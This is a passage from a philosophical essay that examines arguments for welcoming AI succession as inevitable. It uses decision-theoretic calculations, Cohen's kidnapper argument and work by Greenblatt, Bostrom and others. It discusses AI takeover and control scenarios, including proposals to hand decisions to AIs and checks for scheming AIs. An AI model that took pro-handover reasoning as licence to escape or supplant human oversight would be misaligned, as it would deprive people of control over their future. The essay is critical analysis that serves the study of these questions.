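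The calculation therefore favors welcome because it assumes that effort makes no difference to the probability, not because the probability is high. A homeowner who assumed that sprinklers made no difference to the chance of fire destroying his house would never install any, however common fires were.

Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it gives a better result however things turn out. Welcome appears to dominate effort, since people lose 60 instead of 95 if succession happens and nothing instead of 5 if it doesn't. But dominance reasoning is reliable only when the choice doesn't affect how things turn out. The Londoner who ignored the siren could have used the same reasoning to stay in bed, because a bed is more comfortable than a shelter whether or not a bomb is going to kill him. His mistake would have been to overlook that going to the shelter affects whether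 he is killed.

The defender can reply that she uses one probability because she thinks p(R) and p(W) are the same. That is a legitimate claim, but she needs evidence about what effort would achieve, which a confident forecast doesn't supply. The forecaster who put succession at 96 per cent did so only because humanity was unlikely to try. With that forecaster's figures of 0.4 for p(R) and 0.99 for p(W), people who welcomed succession would expect to lose about 59, and people who made the effort would expect to lose 41.

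Some researchers have estimated the risk separately for different courses of action. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations that differ in how much governments and companies do to keep AI from escaping human control. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent in the most favourable situation and 75 per cent in the least favourable, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one person's judgements, and a takeover by misaligned AI is only one form of succession. Still, if the losses above applied, people would expect to lose 45 with almost no effort and about 6 with the best effort, before counting any losses from the effort itself. The best effort would therefore be worthwhile if it caused a loss of less than about 39.

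However, nobody can simply choose the most favourable situation, because it requires a great deal of political will. Other advantages of a world with that much political will may also explain some of the difference in risk. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on two of the less ambitious plans, including one in which a small team inside an AI company works on safety with a limited share of the computing power. So someone who doubts that governments will do what is needed can still find effort worthwhile, as long as they ask what each level of effort would achieve.

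### When people have already given up

Defeatism can raise p(R) itself, because a serious effort is more likely to fail if few people have trained for the work and governments don't expect one another to keep agreements. Suppose that widespread defeatism raises p(R) from 0.5 to 0.8. Welcoming succession means losing 60, while making the effort means an expected loss of 77 with defeatism and 50 without it. People would therefore be right to welcome succession only in the defeatist society.

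The prudential case is therefore good advice only where people have already accepted it. The defeatists make the right choice in their circumstances but end up 10 worse off than people who never became defeatists. If they had time to restore confidence and would lose less than 10 in doing so, they should restore it and then make the effort.

This result depends on where the threshold lies. If defeatism raised p(R) from 0.2 to 0.5, effort would be the better choice in both societies. If it raised p(R) from 0.7 to 0.9, welcome would be the better choice in both. Defeatism would still do harm in the first case, because more efforts would fail, but it would not make welcome good advice.

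### What delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues think that barriers to a useful technology only delay it. Suppose they are right, and that the same is true of succession. Succession is then certain either way, and people lose 60 by welcoming it and 95 by resisting it. Resisting is still better if the delay is worth more than 35, the difference between the two losses.

How long resistance must delay succession to be worthwhile depends on what people value. Suppose a woman expects to live 40 more years and cares only about her own lifetime. If succession happens now and people welcome it, she loses 60, or 1.5 for each year she lives under it. If people resist it, she loses 2.25 a year, which would be 90 over the same 40 years. Each year of delay reduces her loss by 2.25, so she would need about 16 years of delay to make up for both the worse terms and the effort of resisting. If resistance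 did not worsen the terms, she would lose 1.5 a year in either case, and a little over three years of delay would make up for the effort.

The extra years have other uses. Alignment researchers could work on making the successors more decent, governments could negotiate an agreement that had seemed impossible, and voters could decide which powers they never want machines to have. If an agreement succeeded, people would learn that succession had not been certain. A government that funded none of this work would gain only the delay.

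In a short section headed "Full automation is desirable", Barnett and colleagues argue that delay would do harm by postponing the medical cures they expect, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. If they are right, a year's delay saves the forty-year-old woman a year of living under machines but may deprive her of a cure. The value of delay could then be negative, in which case no length of delay would make up the 35.

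In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom formally models when to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he was 65, replied on his blog that this amounted to accelerationism, which he found abhorrent in the circumstances.

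A simplified version of the surgery comparison shows where the two sides differ. Suppose someone would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 with it, provided that it did not kill everyone at once. He would gain from launching it at any risk of catastrophe below 90 per cent, but he may gain more by waiting. If the risk is 50 per cent now and ten years of safety work would reduce it to 30 per cent, he can expect 200 more years by launching at once and about 276 by waiting, even with a 5 per cent chance of dying during the wait. A very old man with a 50 per cent chance of dying in those ten years can expect only about 148 by waiting, so he should want to launch at once. This may help explain why Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off people favours moving faster still.

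The crux is therefore how quickly safety improves during a delay, and whether anyone besides people alive now counts. If future generations count too, a catastrophe is much worse and a late cure matters less.

The medical argument supports building superintelligence, but it doesn't support succession. If machines under human control could provide the cures, people could have the benefits on Bostrom's timetable and still try to prevent succession. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one is harder to separate from succession, but people also have less reason to expect cures from it.

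### Either the value or the inevitability

The prudential case treats succession as a loss that people should accept. If succession would be a gain, people would not need to be told it was inevitable, because they would have reason to work for it even if it had only a 10 per cent chance. If it would be a serious loss, they have reason to prevent it, and a defender of welcome has to show that prevention would fail or do too much damage. So an advocate who calls succession both wonderful and unstoppable usually relies on only one of these claims to persuade any given reader.

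Barnett and colleagues argue that automation is both inevitable and desirable, though they spend most of their essay on its inevitability. A reader convinced by the promised cures would want automation even if humanity could easily refuse it. The historical argument matters more to a reader who would prefer AI that assists workers, because it implies that this option will not last. But it gives her no reason to hurry, and the only reason Barnett and colleagues offer is the benefits of automation. Their case for haste therefore requires large benefits, but it would hold even if their history of technology were wrong.

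The authors can fairly answer that they are defending two conclusions. They use history to argue that full automation will happen, and its benefits to argue that it should happen soon. These conclusions are consistent, but readers who accept the first may mistakenly feel that it also gives them a reason to welcome automation.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that handing decisions to AIs would be good, and the argument barely depends on whether this is inevitable. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He proposes that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about morality and change their values in response to good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people and better at difficult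 decisions, and could act fast enough for a world in which technology was changing very quickly.

Bentham's Bulldog worries that short-term attempts to prevent a handover would make it less likely ever to happen. This worry makes sense only if p(R) is lower than p(W), which the inevitability premise rules out. Later in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog writes that it is probably inevitable in the long run that humans will not make most important decisions. The two statements are compatible if people can affect the next century but not the next million years. The main argument needs only the first statement, because people who could prevent a handover would give up something valuable by doing so.

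Bentham's Bulldog guesses that humans would give up an enormous amount of value by keeping control. In the best possible world, someone uses the resources of space in the way that is actually right. On this estimate, a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views has less than a tenth of that value, and a world in which nobody steers by moral values has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The blogger expects humans to produce this last kind of world if they keep control. If the best world scores 100, human control would score less than 1, so even a 2 per cent chance that a handover to AI would lead to the best world would justify it, if nothing else were at stake.

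These figures include the welfare of vast numbers of future digital minds. A reader who cares mostly about people alive today and their descendants would score the outcomes very differently. For such readers, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and AIs would decide what to do with everything further away.

The essay also raises a fair objection to the calculations above, which treat a future under human control as involving no loss. Humans have made terrible moral mistakes and may make more. Suppose continued human control is a loss of 30 compared with a future free of such mistakes, and the other losses stay the same. Effort then leads to a loss of 90 if it fails and 30 if it succeeds, plus 5 for the effort itself, so effort is the better choice only if p(R) is below about 0.42. If human control were as bad as a welcomed succession, effort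 would never be worthwhile. A defender of welcome can therefore weaken the case for prevention by criticising human rule, without appealing to inevitability.

Someone who makes a value case may still support a lot of preventive effort. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that AIs are not scheming before humans hand over to them, and wants them to prove themselves first on lesser tasks, such as running a company. The essay also calls for tight regulation of who may build very powerful AI. It opposes rules that would make it harder for AI to make government decisions, but does not oppose limits on AIs that run private firms for profit. A government that followed this advice would fund alignment work and might well delay succession for decades.

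Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives another reason why good successors would require work. Alexander could imagine accepting AIs that were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy, but not an unconscious machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips. He does not expect the kind of AI he would trust with the future to appear by default. He would also want people to fight even an advanced, conscious alien species if it came to kill them for the Earth's resources, so he is most willing to accept successors that do not take over by force.

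On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether succession would be good without saying which AIs would succeed us. Suppose that decent successors would be a gain of 50 and bad ones a loss of 100. If the chance of getting decent ones is 40 per cent, succession has an expected loss of 40. If alignment work raises that chance to 80 per cent, succession has an expected gain of 20. In this example, the value case for succession holds only if the alignment work is done, so someone who used that case as a reason to stop the work would be undermining their own argument.

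### Popper on siding with tomorrow's rulers

An argument for welcome could avoid choosing between value and inevitability by claiming that succession is good *because* it is coming. Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, criticised this idea, moral futurism, in the Marxism of his time. He compared it with "moral positivism", the belief that the existing order sets the standard of right and wrong, or that might is right. Moral futurism holds instead that coming might is right. Under either view, nobody can criticise the rulers on moral grounds, because whoever rules, or will rule, decides what counts as moral.

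Popper thought that moral futurism, the view that coming might is right, differed only in its dates from the conservative view that present might is right. A futurist may accuse a conservative of cowardice for siding with the powers that be, but the conservative can reply that the futurist is siding with tomorrow's rulers. The futurist also has to choose a date, because the future could mean tomorrow or 500 years from now. If AI systems replaced humans in 2050 and something else replaced the AI systems in 2500, the futurist would side with different rulers depending on the date chosen. Popper attributed the appeal of moral futurism partly to the wish to be on the winning side.

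Sutton comes close to moral futurism when he tells people to embrace AI with pride because it is inevitable. If a change is inevitable, it may be prudent to accept it, but that is no reason to be proud of it. Sutton may have other grounds for pride, such as admiration for what people have created. That would be an argument about value, and he could make it without calling succession inevitable.

Popper's criticism does not refute the prudential case. Someone can advise people to accept machine rule while thinking it unjust, just as a shopkeeper can pay protection money without believing that the gang deserves it. Whether this is cowardice or good sense depends on what resistance would achieve. The criticism applies once someone argues that machine rule must be good because it is sure to come.

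A subtler version appeals to the judgement of posterity. Advocates may say that future minds will see people who resisted AI as we see people who defended slavery. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) examines such arguments and finds that they fail even without the assumption that history follows a fixed path. In the case of succession, posterity would be the successors themselves. They would probably approve of their own rise to power whether or not it was good, so their approval would be poor evidence that it was. Their approval would carry more weight if they had first shown that they could judge moral questions well, which Bentham's Bulldog wants people to check before any handover.

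### Not very bad and hard to stop

Many people who are resigned to succession may hold neither of the extreme views, and think instead that it would be a moderate loss, or perhaps none, and difficult to prevent. Barnett, who has little objection to a voluntary transfer of power, is near the favourable end of this range. For such people, seeing some value in succession and thinking it somewhat inevitable may together be enough to accept it.

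The original calculation shows how the two combine if effort still counts as a loss of 5 and a resisted succession is always 30 worse than a welcomed one.

| Loss from a welcomed succession | Effort is better if p(R) is below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | never better |

A person who puts the loss at 10 should welcome succession unless effort would prevent it at least 87 per cent of the time, so they can welcome it without believing it is inevitable. This is a reasonable position, and opponents who argue only against inevitability have not answered it.

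Uncertainty about whether succession would be good makes waiting more attractive. Suppose succession has an even chance of being a gain of 40 or a loss of 60, and nobody can yet tell which. People who welcome it now can expect to lose 10. If they wait until they can tell, lose 5 by waiting, and accept succession only if it would be good, they can expect to gain 15. Even if their refusal failed half the time and they then lost 90, they would expect to lose only 7.5. Bentham's Bulldog objects that human control can also lock in bad institutions, so keeping power is not obviously less risky than handing it over. But people who keep power can still hand it over later, while a handover can be reversed only if the AIs allow it. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this and would like an early handover to include a legal process for reversing it.

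The moderate position also depends on how its holder arrived at the figure of 10. The students who minded a fee increase less when they thought it likely had learned nothing new about the fees. Suppose that someone would have put the loss from succession at 60 if he had thought it avoidable, but puts it at 10 after years of hearing that nobody can stop it. If p(R) is 0.4, effort is the better choice at his original figure, with an expected loss of 41 compared with 60 for welcome. At his new figure, welcome is better, with an expected loss of 10 compared with 21 for effort. His estimate of p(R) has not changed, so the belief in inevitability has changed his decision only by changing how he feels about the outcome. To avoid this, he would have to judge how bad succession would be as if people could still prevent it, and only then ask whether they can.

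## Whether the argument undermines itself

Critics of the prudential case often complain that it undermines itself. They may mean that its premises contradict one another, that its first premise has no support apart from its conclusion, or that its proponents present something they are helping to cause as a fact of nature. These complaints need separate treatment, because an argument can be circular without being inconsistent, and making it can discredit its proponents even if it is sound.

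### The premises are consistent

The premises of the prudential case can all be true together. Succession could be bound to happen, resistance could do harm, and early acceptance could improve the terms. Self-fulfilment doesn't make them conflict either. An advocate who convinces everyone that succession is coming makes that claim more likely to be true, unlike a man who shouts "I am asleep" and so makes his own statement false.

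Even the strong claim that succession will happen *whatever people now do* can become true in this way. Suppose people give up on prevention in 2027 and spend the next twenty years handing armies, courts and companies over to machines. By 2047 this might be impossible to reverse, and the claim would then be true, even though it could have been false in 2027. The argument would have been unsound when people accepted it and sound a generation later because they had accepted it, which is strange but not contradictory.

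In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) accuses the AI industry of another contradiction. Leach studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses described the technology as inevitable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stifle it. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" and also urged them to preserve America's lead. The two claims are compatible if regulation would push AI development abroad without stopping it. But a witness who argues this admits that laws can affect who builds AI and when, which doesn't rule out a good deal of preventive effort.

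### A premise that depends on the conclusion

Suppose a village committee is discussing its summer fair. One member says the committee should cancel because nobody will come. Asked why nobody will come, he says the committee is going to cancel. Both predictions may be right, but the committee can't use low attendance as a reason to cancel when that forecast depends on its own decision to cancel.

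The prudential case is circular in the same way to the extent that succession will happen *because* people welcome it. The earlier illustrative figures set p(R) at 0.4 and p(W) at 0.99. With those figures, a forecaster who thinks humanity is equally likely to resist or to welcome succession should put its probability at about 70 per cent. If she then learns that the prudential case has persuaded nearly everyone, making humanity 95 per cent likely to welcome succession, she should raise her forecast to about 96 per cent. The extra 26 points reflect only how persuasive the argument has been. An advocate who cites the higher figure as evidence for the argument is treating the argument's popularity as a reason to accept it.

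If p(R) were 0.9, the same amount of persuasion would raise the forecast only from about 94 to about 99 per cent. Nearly all the support for the inevitability premise would then not depend on whether people accepted the conclusion, and the charge of circularity would hardly matter. Logic alone therefore cannot establish the charge, because it depends on how well a serious preventive effort would work.

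A defender can also point out that circular reasons are often good ones. In 1960 every Swedish driver had an excellent reason to keep left, because all the others did. But the Swedish parliament couldn't treat that habit as settling whether to move traffic to the right, because it was deciding whether to change the habit. It could only weigh the expense and disruption of the change. It voted for the move in 1963, and traffic changed sides in September 1967. One person can likewise treat everyone else's surrender to AI as a fact and plan around it, but someone advising people in general can't, because the advice is about whether they should surrender.

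Fisher and Severini conclude that those who call AGI inevitable bear a heavy burden of proof because the belief reinforces itself. This is a sensible standard to apply before acting on the claim. If people stop trying to prevent succession, they will never discover that trying would have worked, so a mistaken belief in inevitability is unusually hard to correct. But the standard doesn't make the claim less likely to be true.

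### The kidnapper's argument

G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who argued that a revolution could be inevitable because workers would choose it, later examined what goes wrong when people present their own choices as facts. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, began with a tax cut. In 1988 the British finance minister, Nigel Lawson, had lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut argued that inequality is justified when it makes the worst-off people better off, and that talented rich people would work harder at the lower rate, to everyone's benefit. Cohen left both premises alone and considered how the argument sounds when a rich person puts it to a poor one. He compared it with an argument for paying a ransom:

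1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will not return this child unless her parents pay him.
3. So her parents should pay.

A police officer could give the parents this argument, and they might do well to follow it. If the kidnapper gives it, the premises are just as true and the reasoning just as valid, but he disgraces himself because he is the one who makes the second premise true. The parents can ask him why he won't return the child, which they couldn't sensibly ask the police officer. Crooked Timber's *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a commentary on Cohen, adds that paying may even be prudent as a general policy. The principle the kidnapper appeals to may also be true, but he can't sincerely profess it while acting against it.

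Cohen turned this into what he called the interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other. It fails if some people, only because they are the ones making the argument, face a demand for justification that they can't meet. In Cohen's view, the argument that low taxes are necessary to help the poor fails when the rich make it, because their own decision to work less when taxes are higher makes low taxes necessary.

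He allowed that a speaker might have a good answer. If surgeons could not work as hard at the higher tax rate, they would not be choosing to make the premise true. If they could, they might still be able to justify choosing not to, for example if the work was so gruelling that only high pay made up for it. So a speaker who fails the test owes his listeners a reason other than "it's going to happen" for what he is doing, but failing doesn't prove that he should act differently.

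Speakers can hide that their choice needs a reason by describing themselves from the outside. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay would warn that "academics will go abroad", when they meant that they themselves would go. He didn't think such speakers were necessarily lying. Each person's choice is one of so many similar ones that the pattern comes to look like part of nature.

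AI developers sometimes write this way too. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That sentence omits that companies like his would be handing it over. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by Altman and Amodei, objects to the phrase "it worked" for a similar reason, because "we made it work" would have shown that people had made a choice. Such wording is only slight evidence of bad faith, and Amodei was calling for urgent action against the dangers, not for surrender. But a reader can check any such forecast by replacing "it will happen" with "we will do it" and seeing whether the forecast still justifies anything.

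### Four speakers

An AI developer who makes the prudential case in the first person is saying, "We are going to build machines that will take over from you, and you can't stop us, so you had better welcome them." The natural response is to ask why the developer is building them. The founders of Mechanize could cite the medical cures they expect, a reason that belongs to the value case. They can't answer that automation is inevitable, because their own work would help make it happen.

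AI laboratories could say that somebody else would build powerful AI if they didn't. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic gives a version of this answer, arguing that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have laboratories that care about safety at the frontier. Anthropic may well be right that its rivals would carry on, but they can say the same about Anthropic. If four laboratories each tell the public that the other three will carry on, the public can expect all four to do so but hasn't been told why any of them should.

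A developer can do better by saying what would make it stop. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that a laboratory that paused alone would only change who led the field. Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. If Anthropic would really join such an agreement, it comes much closer to passing Cohen's test, because it no longer asks people to treat its own conduct as fixed.

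Legislators have some control over whether AI is slowed down, but none of them can decide it alone. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate hearings, said of the experts' proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He also compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers, although Congress has a large say in how many there are. Leach thinks belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss any attempt to slow AI down. This is a little hard on Blumenthal, since one senator can't pass a law, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Still, no senator can justify voting against a bill by predicting that Congress will never act, because that vote helps determine whether Congress acts.

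A senator can more reasonably say that China won't stop. In a similar case from Cohen's lectures, Harold Wilson's British government justified some economic policies by the likely reactions of foreign bankers, the so-called gnomes of Zurich. Nobody expected the government to ask the bankers to behave differently. A senator who treats China the same way passes the test if China really can't be persuaded. But if the two governments can negotiate, each can ask the other for its reasons.

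The prudential case holds up best when it is made by a citizen without influence. A bus driver who tells her family that succession is coming and that they should prepare for it has not trained any AI systems and can't forbid anyone else to. If the premises are true, she can make the argument to anyone without embarrassment. But she needn't welcome succession. Cohen points out that the poor might reject a bargain that would make them richer, because people also care about self-respect and about not cooperating with what they think is unfair. Strikers sometimes hold out long after they have lost more in wages than they could gain. The bus driver also has a vote, and if ten million people like her all said that voters would do nothing, they would be predicting their own behavior.

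Humanity as a whole can't blame a takeover on anyone else's choices, so its argument would have to be "We are going to let machines take over, so we should let them." Cohen distinguishes between what is necessary whatever anyone intends and what is necessary only because of some people's intentions. Only the first can give humanity a reason to surrender. A discovery that superintelligence could run on ordinary home computers, where no inspector could find it, would count, but governments' reluctance to negotiate would not. As advice to humanity, then, the prudential case holds only if a real effort to prevent a takeover would be very likely to fail, or if, as the earlier thresholds showed, a failed effort would make things much worse.

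The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised an objection to Cohen that also helps Sutton. He said people can't always summon a motive at will, just as a runner may need competition to run his fastest. Humanity might similarly be unable to cooperate against succession, even though every government could act differently. Cohen admitted he had not shown that a large society of people motivated by equality could last, but he refused to count an inability that came only from habit or from the belief in dispute. By that standard, a defender of Sutton has a point if governments can't agree because nobody can verify a treaty, but can't use their failure to justify the belief that agreement is impossible if that belief is the only thing preventing it.

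### "If we don't, they will"

In a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, considered two arguments that human replacement is necessary and called both thin. The first was that evolution demands it, and the second was that if "we" don't build the machines, "they" will.

Rubin answered the appeal to evolution by arguing that a species has no evolutionary reason to help its competitors replace it, and that the machines should at least have to prove their superiority. He saw no reason for humans to give up before the struggle had properly begun. One might add that if they did, their defeat would show very little about which side was fitter. Rubin also recalled Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which people destroy most of their machines after considering that the machines might evolve past them.

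Rubin (2006), in *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, discussed books by advocates of radical human enhancement. These advocates treated enhancement as an individual choice that nobody should restrict. They also argued that restriction was futile, because somebody else would develop whatever "we" refused to, and a ban would only drive it underground. On this account, individuals are free to remake themselves but cannot collectively decline the project. Rubin replied that the twentieth century had been full of "historical inevitabilities that weren't".

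Rubin was too quick to call the argument thin, since "they will" is a serious reason for "us" to continue when restraint would only help a rival. But like Moravec's argument from competition, the argument doesn't apply to an agreement that binds both sides, and it doesn't show that the machines would make good successors.

Rubin also doubted that people could restrain the technology. In 2003 he thought trying to limit the power of computers was unpromising, because they were so useful and he could see no natural stopping point. He hoped instead to persuade people to value human life as it is. He could still consistently reject the argument from inevitability, because someone can doubt that restraint will work without treating its failure as certain.

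### What defenders can reply

A defender who gives talks or writes essays can correctly say that one voice makes no measurable difference, but the expected harm can still be large. Suppose the choices of 100,000 people affect whether succession happens, and a talk leads 500 of them to raise their credence in it by 0.2. Average credence then rises by 0.001. Under the moderate feedback described earlier, the probability of succession rises by half as much, or one chance in 2,000. If succession went badly for eight billion people, that increase would be as bad, in expectation, as harming four million of them.

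Cohen answers the same excuse with the example of a large band of kidnappers. Any one of them could truthfully say that the child would remain a captive without his involvement, yet he still can't justify telling the parents, "Giving us the money is the only way". Cohen also refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers", each of whom adds too little pain for the victim to notice, though together they cause agony. He concedes that a member of a group may be less responsible than someone who acts alone. The speaker's influence also matters, so an anonymous commenter can use the excuse with far more justification than Sutton, whose audiences include people who build AI.

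A stronger reply for defenders is that rivalry and profit might bring about succession even if nobody thought it inevitable. Axios describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40 per cent of the stock market tied to it. If money on that scale would bring about succession whatever people believed, the inevitability premise has independent support, and the charge of circularity fails.

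The charge of bad faith stands even if belief in succession doesn't help cause it, because the charge concerns what speakers do. Rivalry and profit work through the decisions of developers, investors and officials, who would still be making the premise of inevitability true. A kidnapper's desire for money explains why he won't return the child, but it doesn't excuse him. Pointing to rivalry and profit therefore clears a commentator who only predicts succession, but not a developer who also works to bring it about.

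Cohen's objection applies even to people who sincerely predict succession, as many surely do. Their sincerity clears them of lying, and people don't usually blame a forecaster for an honest forecast. But the kidnapper in Cohen's example may also be sincere when he says that he won't return the child unless the parents pay.

Sincere forecasts about one's own field can also leave out one's own decisions. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei dismissed stopping or even substantially slowing AI as untenable. By November he was proposing a law to slow it, but not halt it. New evidence about the risks may have changed his mind. But he and other heads of laboratories had also become willing to go further to slow AI, which a forecast that treated their conduct as fixed could not have allowed for.

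Some defenders say that accepting succession is compatible with shaping it. *Human agency at stake*, an essay responding to the debate over technological determinism, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency. Sutton likewise wants people to embrace succession and still try to make the future good. This is a good answer to the charge that they recommend idleness. But these defenders need to explain why people who can't cooperate well enough to prevent succession could still secure decent terms. The comfortable pensioners Moravec imagined, for example, depended on tax laws and on companies that reliably obeyed them.

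Shaping succession may be possible even if preventing it is not, at least while giving an AI decent values does little to slow a laboratory down or reduce its profit. A laboratory can try to do this without waiting for its rivals, whereas a halt needs everyone near the frontier to take part. If decent values became a serious disadvantage, competition would push laboratories to cut back on them, and the people hoping for succession on good terms would need the same kind of agreement that they had called impossible.

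Finally, defenders can accuse their opponents of relying on self-fulfilling claims too. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace". If other laboratories believe him, they have more reason to slow down, so his forecast may come true partly because he made it. Anyone who objects to self-fulfilling forecasts in general must therefore object to his as well.

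The parallel is real, but claiming that a pause *can* work differs from claiming that succession *will* happen whatever people do. Axios quoted Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, as writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." He openly says that the outcome depends on what people do. Someone who asserts the inevitability premise denies this dependence, even if it exists. Advocates of a pause can therefore admit that their plan needs people to believe in it without weakening their case.

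Cohen's test still applies to them. When Pachocki says he expects slowdowns, a listener can fairly ask whether OpenAI will slow down, since he is partly forecasting his own employer's conduct. Advocates of a pause also need evidence that it would work. Unfounded hope can do harm too, because in the stag hunt a government that restrains itself on a false assurance gets the worst payoff.

### The general and the doctor

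A general who tells his troops that the war is lost may make defeat more likely. Suppose an army has a 50 per cent chance of defeat if it fights on and a 95 per cent chance if it loses heart. If the general's announcement makes the army lose heart, it nearly doubles the chance of defeat, and the defeat would seem to prove him right. He would also fail Cohen's test, because the soldiers could ask what he himself intended to do about the war.

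Real cases are less clear. On 17 June 1940 Marshal Pétain, the new French prime minister, announced on the radio that the fighting must stop. Many French soldiers surrendered in the five days before France signed an armistice. But the Germans had already taken Paris, and the army in France was close to collapse. On 18 June Charles de Gaulle argued from London that the defeat was not final, since France still had an empire and allies. Pétain's announcement probably hastened a defeat in France that was coming anyway, and discouraged people from continuing the war elsewhere, which might have been possible.

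A doctor who accurately tells a patient that no treatment can stop his cancer is in a different position, because he will die of it whether or not she tells him. Knowing lets him put his affairs in order, see his family and refuse treatments that would only make him suffer. The doctor didn't cause the disease, so she only has to justify her decision to tell him.

Doctors' predictions can also be self-fulfilling. When intensive-care doctors expect an unconscious patient to die, they may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. If they count that death as evidence that similar patients can't recover, they will be more confident in the next poor prognosis. They can find out whether they are right only by continuing to treat some of those patients.

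Saying that AI succession is inevitable is like the general's announcement if three conditions hold. A serious effort to prevent succession must have a real chance of working, so that p(R) is well below p(W). The effort must also depend on morale, so that people who expect it to fail would contribute less. And the speaker must influence people whose contributions matter. If p(R) is nearly as high as p(W), the speaker is more like the doctor, even if the forecast is discouraging.

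The events of 2026 suggest that people can slow AI development at least briefly, but nobody has measured how much fatalistic talk discourages the engineers and legislators who could do so. The comparison also depends on the period. Someone who tells the public that humans won't be the dominant intelligence in a million years is much like the doctor, but someone who tells the staff of a leading AI laboratory that nothing can stop succession in the next ten years is more like the general, because some of those listeners could help to stop it.

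## What to believe and say when belief affects the outcome

A researcher who thinks succession is likely may not know whether she is more like the general or the doctor. If she gives her actual estimate, some people may stop trying to prevent succession, which may make it more likely, but giving a lower estimate would deceive people who rely on her.

Honesty does not always determine which number a forecaster should announce. In the earlier example of strong feedback, the probability of succession could stay at either 20 or 95 per cent, depending on what people believed, so a forecaster whom everyone trusted would be right whichever of the two she announced. Philosophers have studied cases like this mainly by asking what one person should believe about their own actions.

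### James's climber

The American philosopher William James, in *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay reprinted in his 1897 book *The Will to Believe*, imagines himself stuck on a mountain in the Alps. His only escape is a terrible leap, and he has never tried anything like it. If he is confident, his feet are steady and he lands safely. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. Whichever belief he holds comes true, so James thinks he should believe the one he wants to be true.

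James's argument covers only facts that depend partly on a person's own effort, when the person can't make that effort without some faith in the result. He thought wishes should play no part in beliefs about the past or the future movements of the stars. To the objection that one person's contribution is too small to matter, he replied that a person's response and its results, even when tiny, can change the character of the whole world, as a feather can tip a huge unstable mass. But most masses are stable, and most people's responses would not change the politics of AI.

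James used the same reasoning against an evolutionary ethics that defined the good as whatever is destined to prevail. He imagined a people who foresee that a small neighboring tribe will eventually wipe them out if nobody interferes. They can destroy the tribe and survive, or help the tribe and be replaced. Either way they will have backed the winner, so a rule of backing the winner gives them no guidance. Popper objected that such a rule doesn't specify a date for judging who has won. James's objection is more basic, because people who can affect the result have no settled winner to back. He allowed that the rule might suit people with no influence on the outcome, but the staff of a leading AI laboratory do have influence.

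### Velleman's epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman gave a more exact account of cases in which either of two beliefs would be true if held. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, quotes his definition of epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions "without risk of being wrong". Her example is Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is inclined to do both. Velleman thinks people want to know what they are doing, which gives Tamsin an extra push towards whatever she expects to do. She therefore does whichever she believes she will do, and in Velleman's view that belief is her decision.

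He also discusses a doctor who tells a nurse where to take a patient. Even if all the evidence proves that the patient will go to one ward, the doctor would be right if he named another, because the nurse would follow his instruction. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's explanation that even if the present state of the world leaves only one way for things to turn out, people may have more than one description of the future that would be correct if they gave it.

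Tamsin needs evidence that her belief would fulfil itself. If somebody has glued her to her armchair, believing that she will go to bed won't make it true. Fernandes thinks Velleman claims too much even when Tamsin has this evidence. She may be justified in her belief once she has it, but that doesn't justify forming it, and people can't usually adopt a belief just by choosing to.

Fernandes prefers to explain the feeling of freedom by ignorance, drawing partly on the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi held that a person can treat an option as available only if her beliefs don't rule it out. On his view, a government can still deliberate about stopping AI development if it is 95 per cent sure it will continue, but not if it is completely certain, so the last five percentage points may matter more than their size suggests.

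### Who has this freedom about AI

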